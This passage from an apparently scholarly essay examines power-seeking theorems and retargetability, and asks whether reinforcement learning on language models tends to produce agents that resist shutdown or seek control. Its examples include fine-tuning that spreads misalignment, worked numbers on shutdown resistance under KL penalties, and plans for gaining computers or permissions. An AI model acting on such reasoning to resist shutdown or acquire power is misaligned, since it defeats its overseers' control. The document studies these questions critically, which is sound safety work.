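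A rise from 60% to 80% is therefore a shift of 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% is a shift of 0.2. Averaged over the behaviours and sets of examples, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Deception rose in every model, but its shifts look larger because it was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%. For 12 of the 13 sets of examples, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models barely changed.

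Some of the extreme results may have other causes. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may be why its score hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once.

None of the eight behaviours is itself power-seeking. But Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things directly. The insecure code data concerned only programming, yet training on it made models more inclined to seek control. Turner and colleagues' reply depends on this kind of evidence, although the researchers who trained these models chose bad examples on purpose,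 which a company would try not to do.

The effects of good examples can spread in the same way. Training Claude on advice to users about their dilemmas changed what it did in its own, so a small amount of training can change many behaviours together. An orbit has no equivalent of this, because swapping the rewards of two states leaves the rewards of all the others unchanged.

Researchers disagree about why. *Follow the Gradient* summarises one account, in which different kinds of bad fine-tuning lead to a shared internal representation of general misalignment, and behaving badly in general is a more stable solution for the network than behaving badly on one task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that the fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Where a flawed reward leads depends on the network's associations between kinds of bad conduct if the first account is right,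 and more on what the network was like before its safety training if the second is. Either way, the reward function used in the last stage of training is only part of what determines the system's goals, and much of the rest comes from elsewhere.

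## Whether greater capability brings policies closer to optimal

Even if a trained system pursues a known reward function, Step 4 also requires it to do so well enough to behave like an optimal policy. Learned policies rarely do, but *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes learning as improving a policy so that it performs optimally for the given reward. On this view, training moves a policy toward the optimal one, even if no system has reached it yet. Mathematicians have proved that some training methods converge to an optimal policy, but only under conditions that the training of large networks doesn't meet.

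### What the convergence proofs assume

One such method is Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, which estimates the discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the program adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the step size. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) shows that the table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The policy that picks the action with the highest entry in each state is then optimal.

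*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for policy gradients when the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every state. If training can start in any state, the steps are small enough, and the program computes the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples, the policy's value approaches the optimal value in every state. The paper leaves open whether this still holds when training never starts in some states.

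Large networks don't meet these conditions. For a language model, each text so far is a separate state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so training can visit only a tiny fraction of them. A network uses the same weights in every state, which is how it can respond sensibly to a text it has never seen. But this also means that an update made in one state changes the policy in others, and the proofs for tables don't cover this.

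Sharing weights between states can prevent Q-learning from converging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an example from 1995 with only six states, in which the weights grow without limit. This can happen when a program that shares weights also updates estimates from other estimates and trains on data from a different policy. Engineers have techniques that stabilise this combination, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the guarantees for tables don't automatically apply to networks.

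Policy-gradient methods can instead settle on the second-best option. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, study a single choice between four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. The policy has just two weights, u and v, and gives more probability to actions with higher scores. In one example, the scores are:

| Worth of action | Score |
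|---|---|
| 9 | −2v |
| 8 | v |
| 7 | −u |
| 6 | 2u |

Training from the starting point they chose settles on the action worth 8, with v large. To favour the action worth 9, v would have to become negative. But lowering v initially shifts probability to the actions worth 7 and 6, which reduces the average reward, so the gradient pushes v back up. If the actions worth 8 and 7 swap scoring rules, the same method finds the best action from any starting point.

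Mei and colleagues also prove that policy gradients can find the best action even when the weights can't represent the rewards accurately, as long as the weights can rank the actions correctly and the scoring rules meet one further condition. But the proof covers only a single decision and a very simple kind of policy, so it doesn't guarantee this for a large network making many decisions.

A levelled-off training curve does not show that a policy is close to optimal. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the gradient can be small either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it rarely visits the states where it could do better.

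### From the limit to finite training

Real training stops after a finite time, so even a method that converges may never produce an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but don't prove, that this often doesn't matter. Suppose a method's choice probabilities approach a limit as training gets longer, and in that limit most members of every orbit favour one option. They expect that, under "rather mild conditions", most members of every orbit will also favour that option after some finite amount of training.

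Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. At γ = 0.9, less than 0.003% of the initial error remains after 100 rounds, so the random starting values hardly matter. At γ = 0.99, up to 37% remains after 100 rounds.

For a single orbit, the conjecture is easy to prove if there are no ties. The orbit has finitely many members, so if the limit strictly favours one option for each of them, all of those preferences will hold after some finite time. The conjecture can fail when there are ties. Suppose two options are tied in the limit for every member, but after t rounds each member favours the second option by 1/t. The limit satisfies the technical definition of "most" for the first option, because ties count for neither side, but the whole orbit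 favours the second at every finite time. Near-ties also take longer to resolve, so there may be no single length of training that is long enough for every reward function.

The larger difficulty is that the conjecture assumes a method that approaches optimality. Value iteration does this because it uses a complete model of the environment and updates every state. Developers of language models start from a pretrained network because they want to keep much of what it has learned, so they don't want further training to erase the effect of that starting point.

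### High average reward and rare decisions

Suppose the total reward in an episode is always between 0 and 1, and someone tries to shut the system down in one episode in 1,000. Take two policies that differ only in what they do once this happens. They have the same average reward in the other 999 episodes, so

difference in overall average = 0.001 × difference in episodes with a shutdown attempt ≤ 0.001.

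An otherwise optimal policy is therefore within 0.1% of the best possible average reward, whether it accepts every shutdown or resists every one. If no shutdown attempts occur in training, both policies get the same reward.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect. If each episode is a pass or a fail and about half pass, distinguishing averages that are 0.001 apart takes roughly two million episodes with each policy. Developers can detect the difference much more easily by looking only at episodes with a shutdown attempt, where it may be as large as 1, but they have to think of that situation first.

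Training is slow to correct rare choices for the same reason. In Agarwal and colleagues' formula for a policy stored as a table, the gradient for each state is proportional to how often the policy visits it. Other things being equal, a choice that comes up once in 1,000 episodes changes a thousand times more slowly than one that comes up in all of them. In a neural network, updates from common situations also affect the rare choice, so whether the policy accepts or resists shutdown may depend mostly on how the network generalises.

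The result is different when shutdown is common and forfeits a lot of reward. Suppose that in 20% of episodes the system faces a shutdown that it could avoid and that would forfeit its entire reward of 1. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible can then allow shutdown in at most 5% of those episodes, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. In such training, we should expect better policies to avoid shutdown more reliably, unless the developers also reward accepting it.

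Turner's thesis extends the 2021 results to policies that are only nearly optimal. Such a policy must come within ε of the best possible reward per step from every state, however rarely that state occurs, which is a stricter standard than a high average. If an action both seeks strictly more POWER than another and is strictly more likely to be optimal, then both comparisons still hold for some positive ε. Turner cautions that ε may be extremely small and that the results "do not seem very practically interesting".

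In the robot example, Workshop was worth 2 and Off was worth 1, so switching off earns 1 less per step than the optimal policy and counts as nearly optimal once ε reaches 1. When ε is as large as the range of rewards, every policy counts as nearly optimal. Turner adds that an agent may seek POWER less often than the results suggest, depending on how it chooses among nearly optimal policies.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

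The penalty that many developers subtract from the reward keeps a language model close to the network as it was before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. If π₀ is the reference model's probability for an answer and π the new one, the objective is

average of R(x, y) − β × average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty and both averages are over the new policy's answers. At the optimum, R − β log(π/π₀) has to be the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting some probability from one answer to another would help. Rearranging this gives the solution that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

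π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that we scale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model resists shutdown with probability 0.001, resisting earns one unit more reward than the alternatives, and β is 0.2. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of resisting by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to only 13%. Without the penalty, an optimal policy would always resist. The result is very sensitive to β and to the size of the advantage:

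| β | Resists if the advantage is 1 | Resists if the advantage is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.11% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.16% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Developers often use penalty values near the bottom of this table. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common choice for tasks with automatic scoring. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 0.001 on such tasks, and no penalty in its main experiments on tasks without automatic checks. With a penalty this weak, the optimum is close to pure reward maximisation whenever one answer has a clearly higher reward than the others. However, any answer that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability at the optimum.

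Long tasks weaken the penalty's effect further. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives the same formula for sequences of actions, with long-run value in place of immediate reward. If staying on lets a system collect ten more rewards of 1, the advantage of staying on may be close to 10 rather than 1, and even β = 0.2 then does little to discourage it.

When the penalty is strong enough to matter, it undermines the swapping argument behind the theorems. With β = 0.2, the system in the example resists shutdown 13% of the time when resisting earns 1 and accepting earns 0. If we swap the rewards, it resists less than once in 100,000 times. Accepting is more likely in both cases because swapping the rewards doesn't swap the reference probabilities. If the reference model nearly always resisted, resisting would be more likely in both cases.

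### Power for an agent with limited knowledge

POWER is based on what an optimal policy could achieve from a state, which can be very different from what a real agent could achieve. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER. Informally, it replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows.

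In their example, an agent goes left or right and then chooses from an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half lead to a second. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon know how to reach the first, second and fifth states, but will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

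If only long-run reward counts and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the two sides have the following POWER:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Agent that hasn't found the two rare actions | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The limited agent seeks power by going left, and the ideal agent seeks it by going right. An agent that keeps learning could go left more and more reliably, then switch to the right once it finds the rare actions. Until it switched, its behaviour and the optimal policy would be poor guides to each other.

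The same definition gives some support to the argument from capability. An agent that knows how to reach only one lasting state while on has a POWER of 1/2 if it stays on, no more than in a shutdown state. If it learns to reach two more, its POWER from staying on rises to 3/4, so staying on is worth more to a more capable agent. But POWER measures an agent's prospects, and Turner and colleagues don't prove that training leads agents to improve them.

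### Good results without a unique optimum

Recent work on language models shows why success at a task is weak evidence that a model is optimal for a particular reward function. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs* compares models trained with rewards based on whether the answer is correct, on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, or on the logarithm of that probability. On tasks with checkable answers, the models had similar success rates when they always chose the most likely next token. These rewards can rank policies differently, so we can't tell from a success rate which reward a model comes closest to maximising.

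When the reward is 1 for any valid answer and 0 otherwise, a policy that always gives the same valid answer is just as optimal as one that gives many different ones. The reward doesn't distinguish between these policies, so which one training produces depends on the network and the training method. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly and β is small, training tends towards policies that give fewer and fewer of the valid answers.

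These results fit Ngo's objection that an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. A model can be very good at a task because it has learned methods that work across many problems, yet still make choices in unusual situations that are far from optimal for its training reward. Turner and Tadepalli accept that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal for their reward. They base their argument instead on the claim that better training methods are easier to redirect from one outcome to another.

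## The extension to non-optimal training: retargetability

The swapping argument behind the 2021 theorems requires only that when two outcomes trade rewards, the agent's choice changes to match. A perfect maximiser has this property, but so do many worse decision-makers. Turner and Tadepalli call a version of it retargetability and prove, without assuming optimality, that it produces the same kind of majority.

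### The definition and the counting proof

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" describes a decision-maker by a function f(X | θ), the probability that it brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. In the Pac-Man example, θ lists the three utilities, the set A contains only death, and the set B contains the cherry and the apple. In general, θ can be anything that can be permuted, and its orbit is again the set of its rearrangements.

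A decision-maker is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ reverses every choice in favour of A:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φ·θ) > f(A | φ·θ).

If Pac-Man maximises utility, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this, because whenever death was best before the swap, the cherry is best after it.

The n-fold version requires n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ. Let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration. For every θ in Θ that makes A more likely than B:

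- each φᵢ·θ has to make B more likely than A
- each φᵢ·θ has to be in Θ
- two different permutations must never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit.

Theorem 3.6 states that if f is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

#{θ′ with f(B | θ′) > f(A | θ′)} ≥ n × #{θ′ with f(A | θ′) > f(B | θ′)}.

The proof is a short count:

1. Take all the members of an orbit that favour A, and suppose there are k of them.
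2. Apply φ₁ to each. A permutation never turns two different parameters into the same one, so this gives k different parameters. By the first two conditions, they all favour B and belong to Θ.
3. Do the same with φ₂ to φₙ. By the third condition, the n groups don't overlap.
4. At least n × k members of the orbit therefore favour B.

In the Pac-Man example, two arrangements favour death. Swapping death with the cherry turns them into two that favour survival, and swapping death with the apple turns them into two others, so the arrangements that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by two to one.

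The theorem also shows that having more copies of the smaller set of options guarantees a larger majority, which settles a question from the 2021 paper. In the two-room example, an agent that cares only about average reward can stay forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit.

### Which decision-makers qualify

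The table shows what several procedures do with the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility/T), so a higher temperature T makes its choices more random. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that reach a threshold, here 3.

| Procedure | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
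| Picks the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always picks death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All but the last are retargetable from death to survival. Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival for the satisficer too, but by their own figures only two of the six do, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds because no arrangement favours death.

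They prove a general result for all the retargetable procedures in the table. Suppose a procedure's choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of its options, B contains n copies of A, and swapping A with any of these copies leaves the full set of options unchanged. Then, among the permuted versions of any utility function, those that make the procedure more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the reverse by at least n to one. The result covers quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options and which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximisers.

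The parameter needn't have anything to do with goals. In another of the paper's examples, a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from death to survival, so five times as many numbers lead to survival as to death.

The formal condition is also weaker than the word "retargetable" suggests. It excludes procedures that always choose A but allows ones that always choose B. For example, a procedure that always picks the cherry can't be redirected, yet it satisfies the condition because it never chooses death, so there is no such choice to reverse.

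When choices are probabilistic, most parameter settings can also favour an outcome without making it likely overall. Suppose a procedure has three settings that we can permute, and it chooses B with probability 51% in two of them and 1% in the third. It is two-fold retargetable from A to B, and two thirds of the settings favour B. But if all three settings are equally likely, it chooses B only about 34% of the time. This can't happen in the Pac-Man example if the procedure depends only on utilities, because each of the three outcomes then has the same average probability over the orbit.

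Choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel randomly. A Pac-Man agent that picks a random final state and navigates to it will usually have to survive for a while, which takes skill at the game. Most of the procedures in the table assume this skill.

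A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several actions pays best, has to acquire it. Turner and Tadepalli consider one with five actions, each with a fixed reward. It usually takes the action that has looked best so far, and with probability ε it explores. After T trials, it has learned to take the best action with probability at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)ᵀ.

With ε = 0.1 and 100 trials, this is about 92%. They prove that the bandit is four-fold retargetable from any one action to the other four. This is a real learning process, but a very simple one, because the agent faces only one decision and can try every option many times.

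### What is retargetable and what seeks power

For a system that learns, retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the trained policy. The training process takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a policy that depends partly on chance. The theorem compares the policies that separate training runs with different parameters would produce.

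The one-weight robot from earlier illustrates the difference. Its training process was retargetable, but swapping the rewards afterwards didn't redirect the finished robot.

This makes the result less dependent on steps 3 and 4 of the inference from theorem to trained system. The result requires only that changing the reward would change where the trained policy ends up, whatever the network has learned internally. The network doesn't have to pursue its reward function or come close to maximising it.

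The extension to retargetability also weakens one of Thorstad's criticisms, the "wise fool problem". He objects that power-seeking theorems treat agents as clever enough to disempower humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that can't account for human cognition. Theorem 3.6 makes no assumptions about cognition, so f could describe a lookup table or a sophisticated reasoner. But applying the theorem still requires showing that f is retargetable, which is hard without knowing how the system works.

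### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will tend to leave the first room.

The first example is an agent that plays for 1,000 steps and maximises the reward of the final screen, where every possible screen has its own reward. Some screens can appear only if the agent has left the first room. Suppose there are N of these and M others, and let n be N/M rounded down. Of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the screens, at least n times as many make the agent leave as make it stay. With 10,000 screens of the first kind and 100 of the second, n would be 100.

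They prove this for a perfect maximiser but don't count the screens. Instead, they argue informally that N is far larger than M, because leaving gives access to more rooms and more combinations of points and items. They also acknowledge that a typical reward function of this kind would look like random noise to a person.

They therefore turn to a more realistic reward, in which each kind of item has a fixed value and the agent's score is the total value of the items it holds at the end. The parameter is now a list of four numbers. They consider real learning algorithms for this reward, and the argument becomes semi-formal.

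DQN, an early algorithm that uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table, fails. Turner and Tadepalli infer from a published score of zero that it never picks up even the first key, which it needs to leave the room. Since only items earn reward, DQN would receive only zero reward whatever the items were worth, and training would produce the same behaviour. Rearranging the four values can't get it out of the room, so it is in the same position as the procedure that always picks death.

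Turner and Tadepalli next imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. The items have different positive values. They reason that a trained policy will stay only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword.

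But this omits one of the listed outcomes, in which the agent leaves and finishes with both items. If the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, staying earns at most 5, while leaving can earn 7. With positive values, both items together are always worth more than the key alone, so an optimal agent will leave regardless of which item is worth more, and the swap doesn't change its choice.

The conclusion holds even more strongly, since every positive valuation favours leaving. But this is because positive values reward collecting more items, which is clear without swapping any values. The swap does work if an item can have negative value. If the key is worth 2 and the sword −1, the agent does best to stay and keep the key. If the values are swapped, it does best to leave and take only the sword. For these two weights alone, however, the orbit splits evenly between staying and leaving, so there is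 no majority for leaving.

The first room contains only a key, and the other three kinds of item are outside. Turner and Tadepalli prove that once a perfect maximiser can reach the whole level, at least three times as many arrangements of the items' values favour leaving the room as favour staying. For example, if one kind of item is worth 1 and the other three are worth −1 each, the agent has a reason to stay only when the key is the valuable item, which is one arrangement in four.

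They expect one actual algorithm, Go-Explore, to be highly retargetable because it can find many combinations of items and remember how to get back to them. Go-Explore was designed to explore games like this one and had recently solved it. Their expectation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training Go-Explore with rearranged item values.

### Whether better training is more retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli compare DQN with Go-Explore and speculate that more impressive algorithms are often impressive because they can redirect an agent from one kind of outcome to another. A good training method should work for many tasks. Any reasonable method will teach an agent to stay at the start of the game for a reward of 1, but only a very good one will teach it to reach the end for the same reward.

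"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" argues that the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes, not because optimal policies have no reason to do so. The paper also speculates that highly trained agents may pursue internal goals, and that different rewards would produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. It predicts that, if this is right, advanced reinforcement learning will train policies that tend to seek power under most reward settings.

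The link between capability and retargetability is convincing for tasks. A method that can train an agent to finish the game, clean a room or write software must respond to what developers reward. But this doesn't determine whether the agent will accept shutdown. A developer might want a method that can teach any of a thousand tasks and also teaches the agent to accept shutdown during every one of them, and an excellent method could do this reliably. It could presumably also train an agent to resist shutdown if someone rewarded resistance, so whether the theorem applies depends on whether Θ includes such rewards.

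### Which parameters count

Turner and Tadepalli made Θ part of the definition partly to exclude implausible parameters. For example, they exclude the reward function that gives every item in Montezuma's Revenge a value of zero. No permutation changes that function, and a network trained on it would tend to stay in the first room, so including even this one parameter would make the condition fail.

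Restricting Θ can also remove the majority, even when the training method stays the same. Suppose an agent can shut down, finish task X or finish task Y, and it always chooses the outcome with the highest reward. Across all six ways of assigning rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, the agent finishes a task in four and shuts down in two. If the developers would use only the two assignments that give shutdown 10, the swaps lead outside Θ, the second condition fails, and the agent always shuts down. If they would use only the two that give shutdown 0, the agent never shuts down.

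Even within a well-chosen Θ, the theorem counts every parameter once, so the earlier objection to treating the 2021 counts as probabilities applies here too. Thorstad directs his detailed criticism at the 2021 model but expects much of it to carry over to the theorems that extend it. In his 2024 paper, he also lists the 2022 result among those that concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown rather than gaining power. He is right on both points, because dropping optimality doesn't change how the theorem counts parameters or defines power.

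### The parameter in present-day post-training

For a language model, it isn't obvious what to permute. When a program scores code by running tests, swapping the rewards for passing and failing would train the model to write failing code. With human preference data, one could reverse the labels that mark which of two answers is better. A written specification has no natural set of permutations, since shuffling its words would mostly produce nonsense.

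Post-training is retargetable in the sense that training on different answers to the same prompts can change a model's behaviour, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed. But suppose the only outcomes are accepting and resisting shutdown, and swapping their rewards always reverses the model's choice. The model then resists under exactly one of the two reward assignments. The theorem implies that more assignments lead to resisting than to accepting only if several distinct outcomes require resisting and the parameter can assign a separate value to each.

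The pretrained network also affects whether training is retargetable. In the earlier example of a penalty for moving away from the reference model, accepting shutdown stays more likely at β = 0.2 whichever choice earns more, so training to the penalised optimum isn't retargetable towards resisting. At β = 0.04, the optimal policy nearly always makes the choice that earns more, so training is retargetable. It becomes retargetable when β falls below about 0.145. Whether the theorem's condition holds can therefore depend on a single training setting.

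Quantilisers raise a similar problem. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for a quantiliser that starts with all options equally likely. They conjecture that it extends to unequal starting probabilities, as long as no option in A starts out more likely than any option in B. A pretrained model that nearly always accepts shutdown doesn't meet that requirement.

### Where the result does not apply

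Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. They list three situations in which the results are either not concerning or not applicable:

- **The AI is aligned with human interests.** People might want a robot that makes maps to prevent others from deactivating it, for example. They add that nobody yet knows how to align highly intelligent agents.
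- **The AI's decision-making isn't retargetable.**
- **The AI's decision-making is retargetable over actions rather than final outcomes.** They consider this less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

The last distinction can reverse a prediction. Suppose the agent in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it moves down. If the parameter assigns a value to each move, most arrangements of those values favour one of the other four moves, and the agent dies. If the parameter assigns values to the screens the agent can end up with, most arrangements favour moving down, because the agent can reach most screens only that way. To predict whether training will tend to produce an agent that survives, one has to know whether the training process responds to moves or to final screens.

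Theorem 3.6 doesn't require a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. They analysed only planning and reinforcement learning, though they thought the theorem might apply in some way to other kinds of machine learning. Their proofs take several pages even for the first room of one Atari game.

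## What training can discover: exploration and credit assignment

DQN never got out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so, by Turner and Tadepalli's reasoning, no reward outside that room could affect the policy it learned. Training can therefore fail to find a strategy even when that strategy is optimal by a wide margin.

### Plans that training never samples

Policy-gradient updates are computed from the network's sampled behaviour, so they can make an untried plan more or less likely only indirectly, by changing weights that also control behaviour the network has tried.

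Suppose a plan for avoiding shutdown needs eight particular choices in a row, and the policy makes each with probability 0.1. The plan then occurs with probability 0.1⁸, or once in 100 million episodes on average. A million episodes have about a 1% chance of containing it at least once. Until it occurs, a reward of 1,000 for completing it has the same effect on training as a reward of 1.

Finding the plan once wouldn't be enough either. Suppose each choice has its own weight, and we use the update rule and learning rate from the one-weight robot. A single reward of 1 would raise the probability of each choice in the plan from 10% to 10.8%, and the plan would still occur only about once in 52 million episodes.

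Training can make a policy less likely to start a good plan. Suppose completing the plan earns a reward of 10, a failed attempt earns nothing, and the usual way of doing the task earns 1. The optimal policy always completes the plan. But a policy that starts the plan and then makes each of the seven remaining choices correctly with probability 0.7 completes only 8.2% of its attempts. Starting the plan earns it 0.82 on average, less than the usual method, so training tends to make the first choice less likely. If the probability were 0.75, starting the plan would earn 1.33 on average, and training would tend to make the first choice more likely.

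In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) encountered the exploration problem with a language model. They wrote programming puzzles in a syntax they had invented, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights found no complete solution in 128 attempts. They then trained it with GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When only complete solutions earned reward, every attempt scored zero and training stalled.

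Sun and colleagues overcame this by first giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. Similarly, if each correct choice in the eight-choice example earned its own reward, the agent would find the first in about ten episodes and could then learn the others one at a time. Training is therefore much more likely to find a power-seeking plan if each step is useful on its own, for example if each new permission also helps with the assigned task.

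### Credit for a decisive action

After an agent finds a useful action, training still has to connect that action to a reward that may come much later. This is the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents fixing software in the SWE-bench benchmark take between 20 and more than 100 turns, and process from 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. The training algorithm GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If an agent makes one decisive move on turn 3 and succeeds on turn 60, the update reinforces everything it did in between as much as that move.

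Over many episodes, the credit for irrelevant actions tends to cancel out, leaving the credit for the decisive one. But this can take many episodes. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its tasks, and one early action would raise that to 60%. If it takes the action in half of its episodes, the difference in success rates reaches twice its standard error (a measure of the noise) after about 400 episodes. If it takes the action in only one episode in 100, about 10,000 episodes are needed. Zhang cautions that the noise doesn't depend on episode length alone, so there is no general formula for how much harder a longer task is.

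The problem shows up even in short tasks. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained a small language model with GRPO on simulated household chores. The model completed 76.7% of chores that needed at most four actions, but only 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. During training, between 39% and 47% of attempts completed part of the chore but received no reward. At the worst point, over 40% of the actions the model repeated in identical situations received positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others.

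Wang and colleagues then added rewards for milestones, such as picking up the right object, and success on the longer chores rose to 92.9%. So developers can greatly improve credit assignment when they know which intermediate steps matter. They would presumably not list "gain control of the server" as a milestone, so training would reinforce a strategy like that only through the noisier signal from the final result, unless the strategy also helped the agent reach the milestones.

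### Short episodes and resets

Gaining power takes time, and an episode may end before the agent recovers the reward it gave up. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward per step, but can spend 20 steps without reward getting access to a second computer, which doubles its rate from then on. In an episode of H steps, it earns 2(H − 20) instead of H, so getting the computer increases its total reward only if the episode lasts more than 40 steps. If the second computer adds only 10% to the agent's rate, the episode has to last more than 220 steps.

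Developers have practical reasons to keep episodes short. *KLong* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of research papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. The researchers considered reinforcement learning on the full task infeasible, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit, such as two hours, and raised the limit in stages. This increased the agent's score from 55.9 to 62.6. An earlier stage, in which the agent imitated recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing such tasks, had produced a larger gain of 17.3 points. Imitation can teach an agent long strategies that it would take too long to find by trial and error.

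Liu and colleagues' system also destroys each sandbox, the isolated computer an agent works on, after use, so an agent that gathered files, passwords or computing power in one episode would lose them before the next. Even if it kept them, the update rule wouldn't credit it for benefits in later episodes, because the rule counts only the reward from the same attempt. Many training environments are also too narrow to allow any gain in power. For example, a model answering a mathematics question without tools has no resources to acquire and no off switch to protect.

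Some of these limits are weakening. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents to summarise their earlier work, so an episode can continue after the text has outgrown what the model can process at once. Longer episodes give an agent more time to benefit from gaining power, but only if it remembers what it has gained. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which a configuration error made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents forgot what they had done and repeated it, and the average episode grew from 22 turns to 30.

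### Strategies a pretrained model already knows

The best reply to the exploration argument is that language models don't start from random behaviour. Their pretraining text describes how people hide mistakes, get hold of passwords and avoid dismissal. The chance of sampling an eight-step plan depends enormously on how likely each choice already is:

| Probability of each choice | Plan succeeds | Expected successes in a million episodes |
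|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | once in 100 million episodes | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | once in 15,000 | 66 |
| 0.5 | once in 256 | 3,906 |
| 0.7 | once in 17 | 57,648 |

At 0.7, the plan succeeds in about 6% of episodes, and a group of 16 attempts has a 61% chance of including at least one success, so training would have many successes to reinforce.

The table treats the choices as independent, but a model that has begun a plan will often continue it. If it makes the first choice with probability 0.01 and each later one with probability 0.95, the plan succeeds in 0.7% of episodes. An update that doubles the probability of the first choice doubles the frequency of the whole plan.

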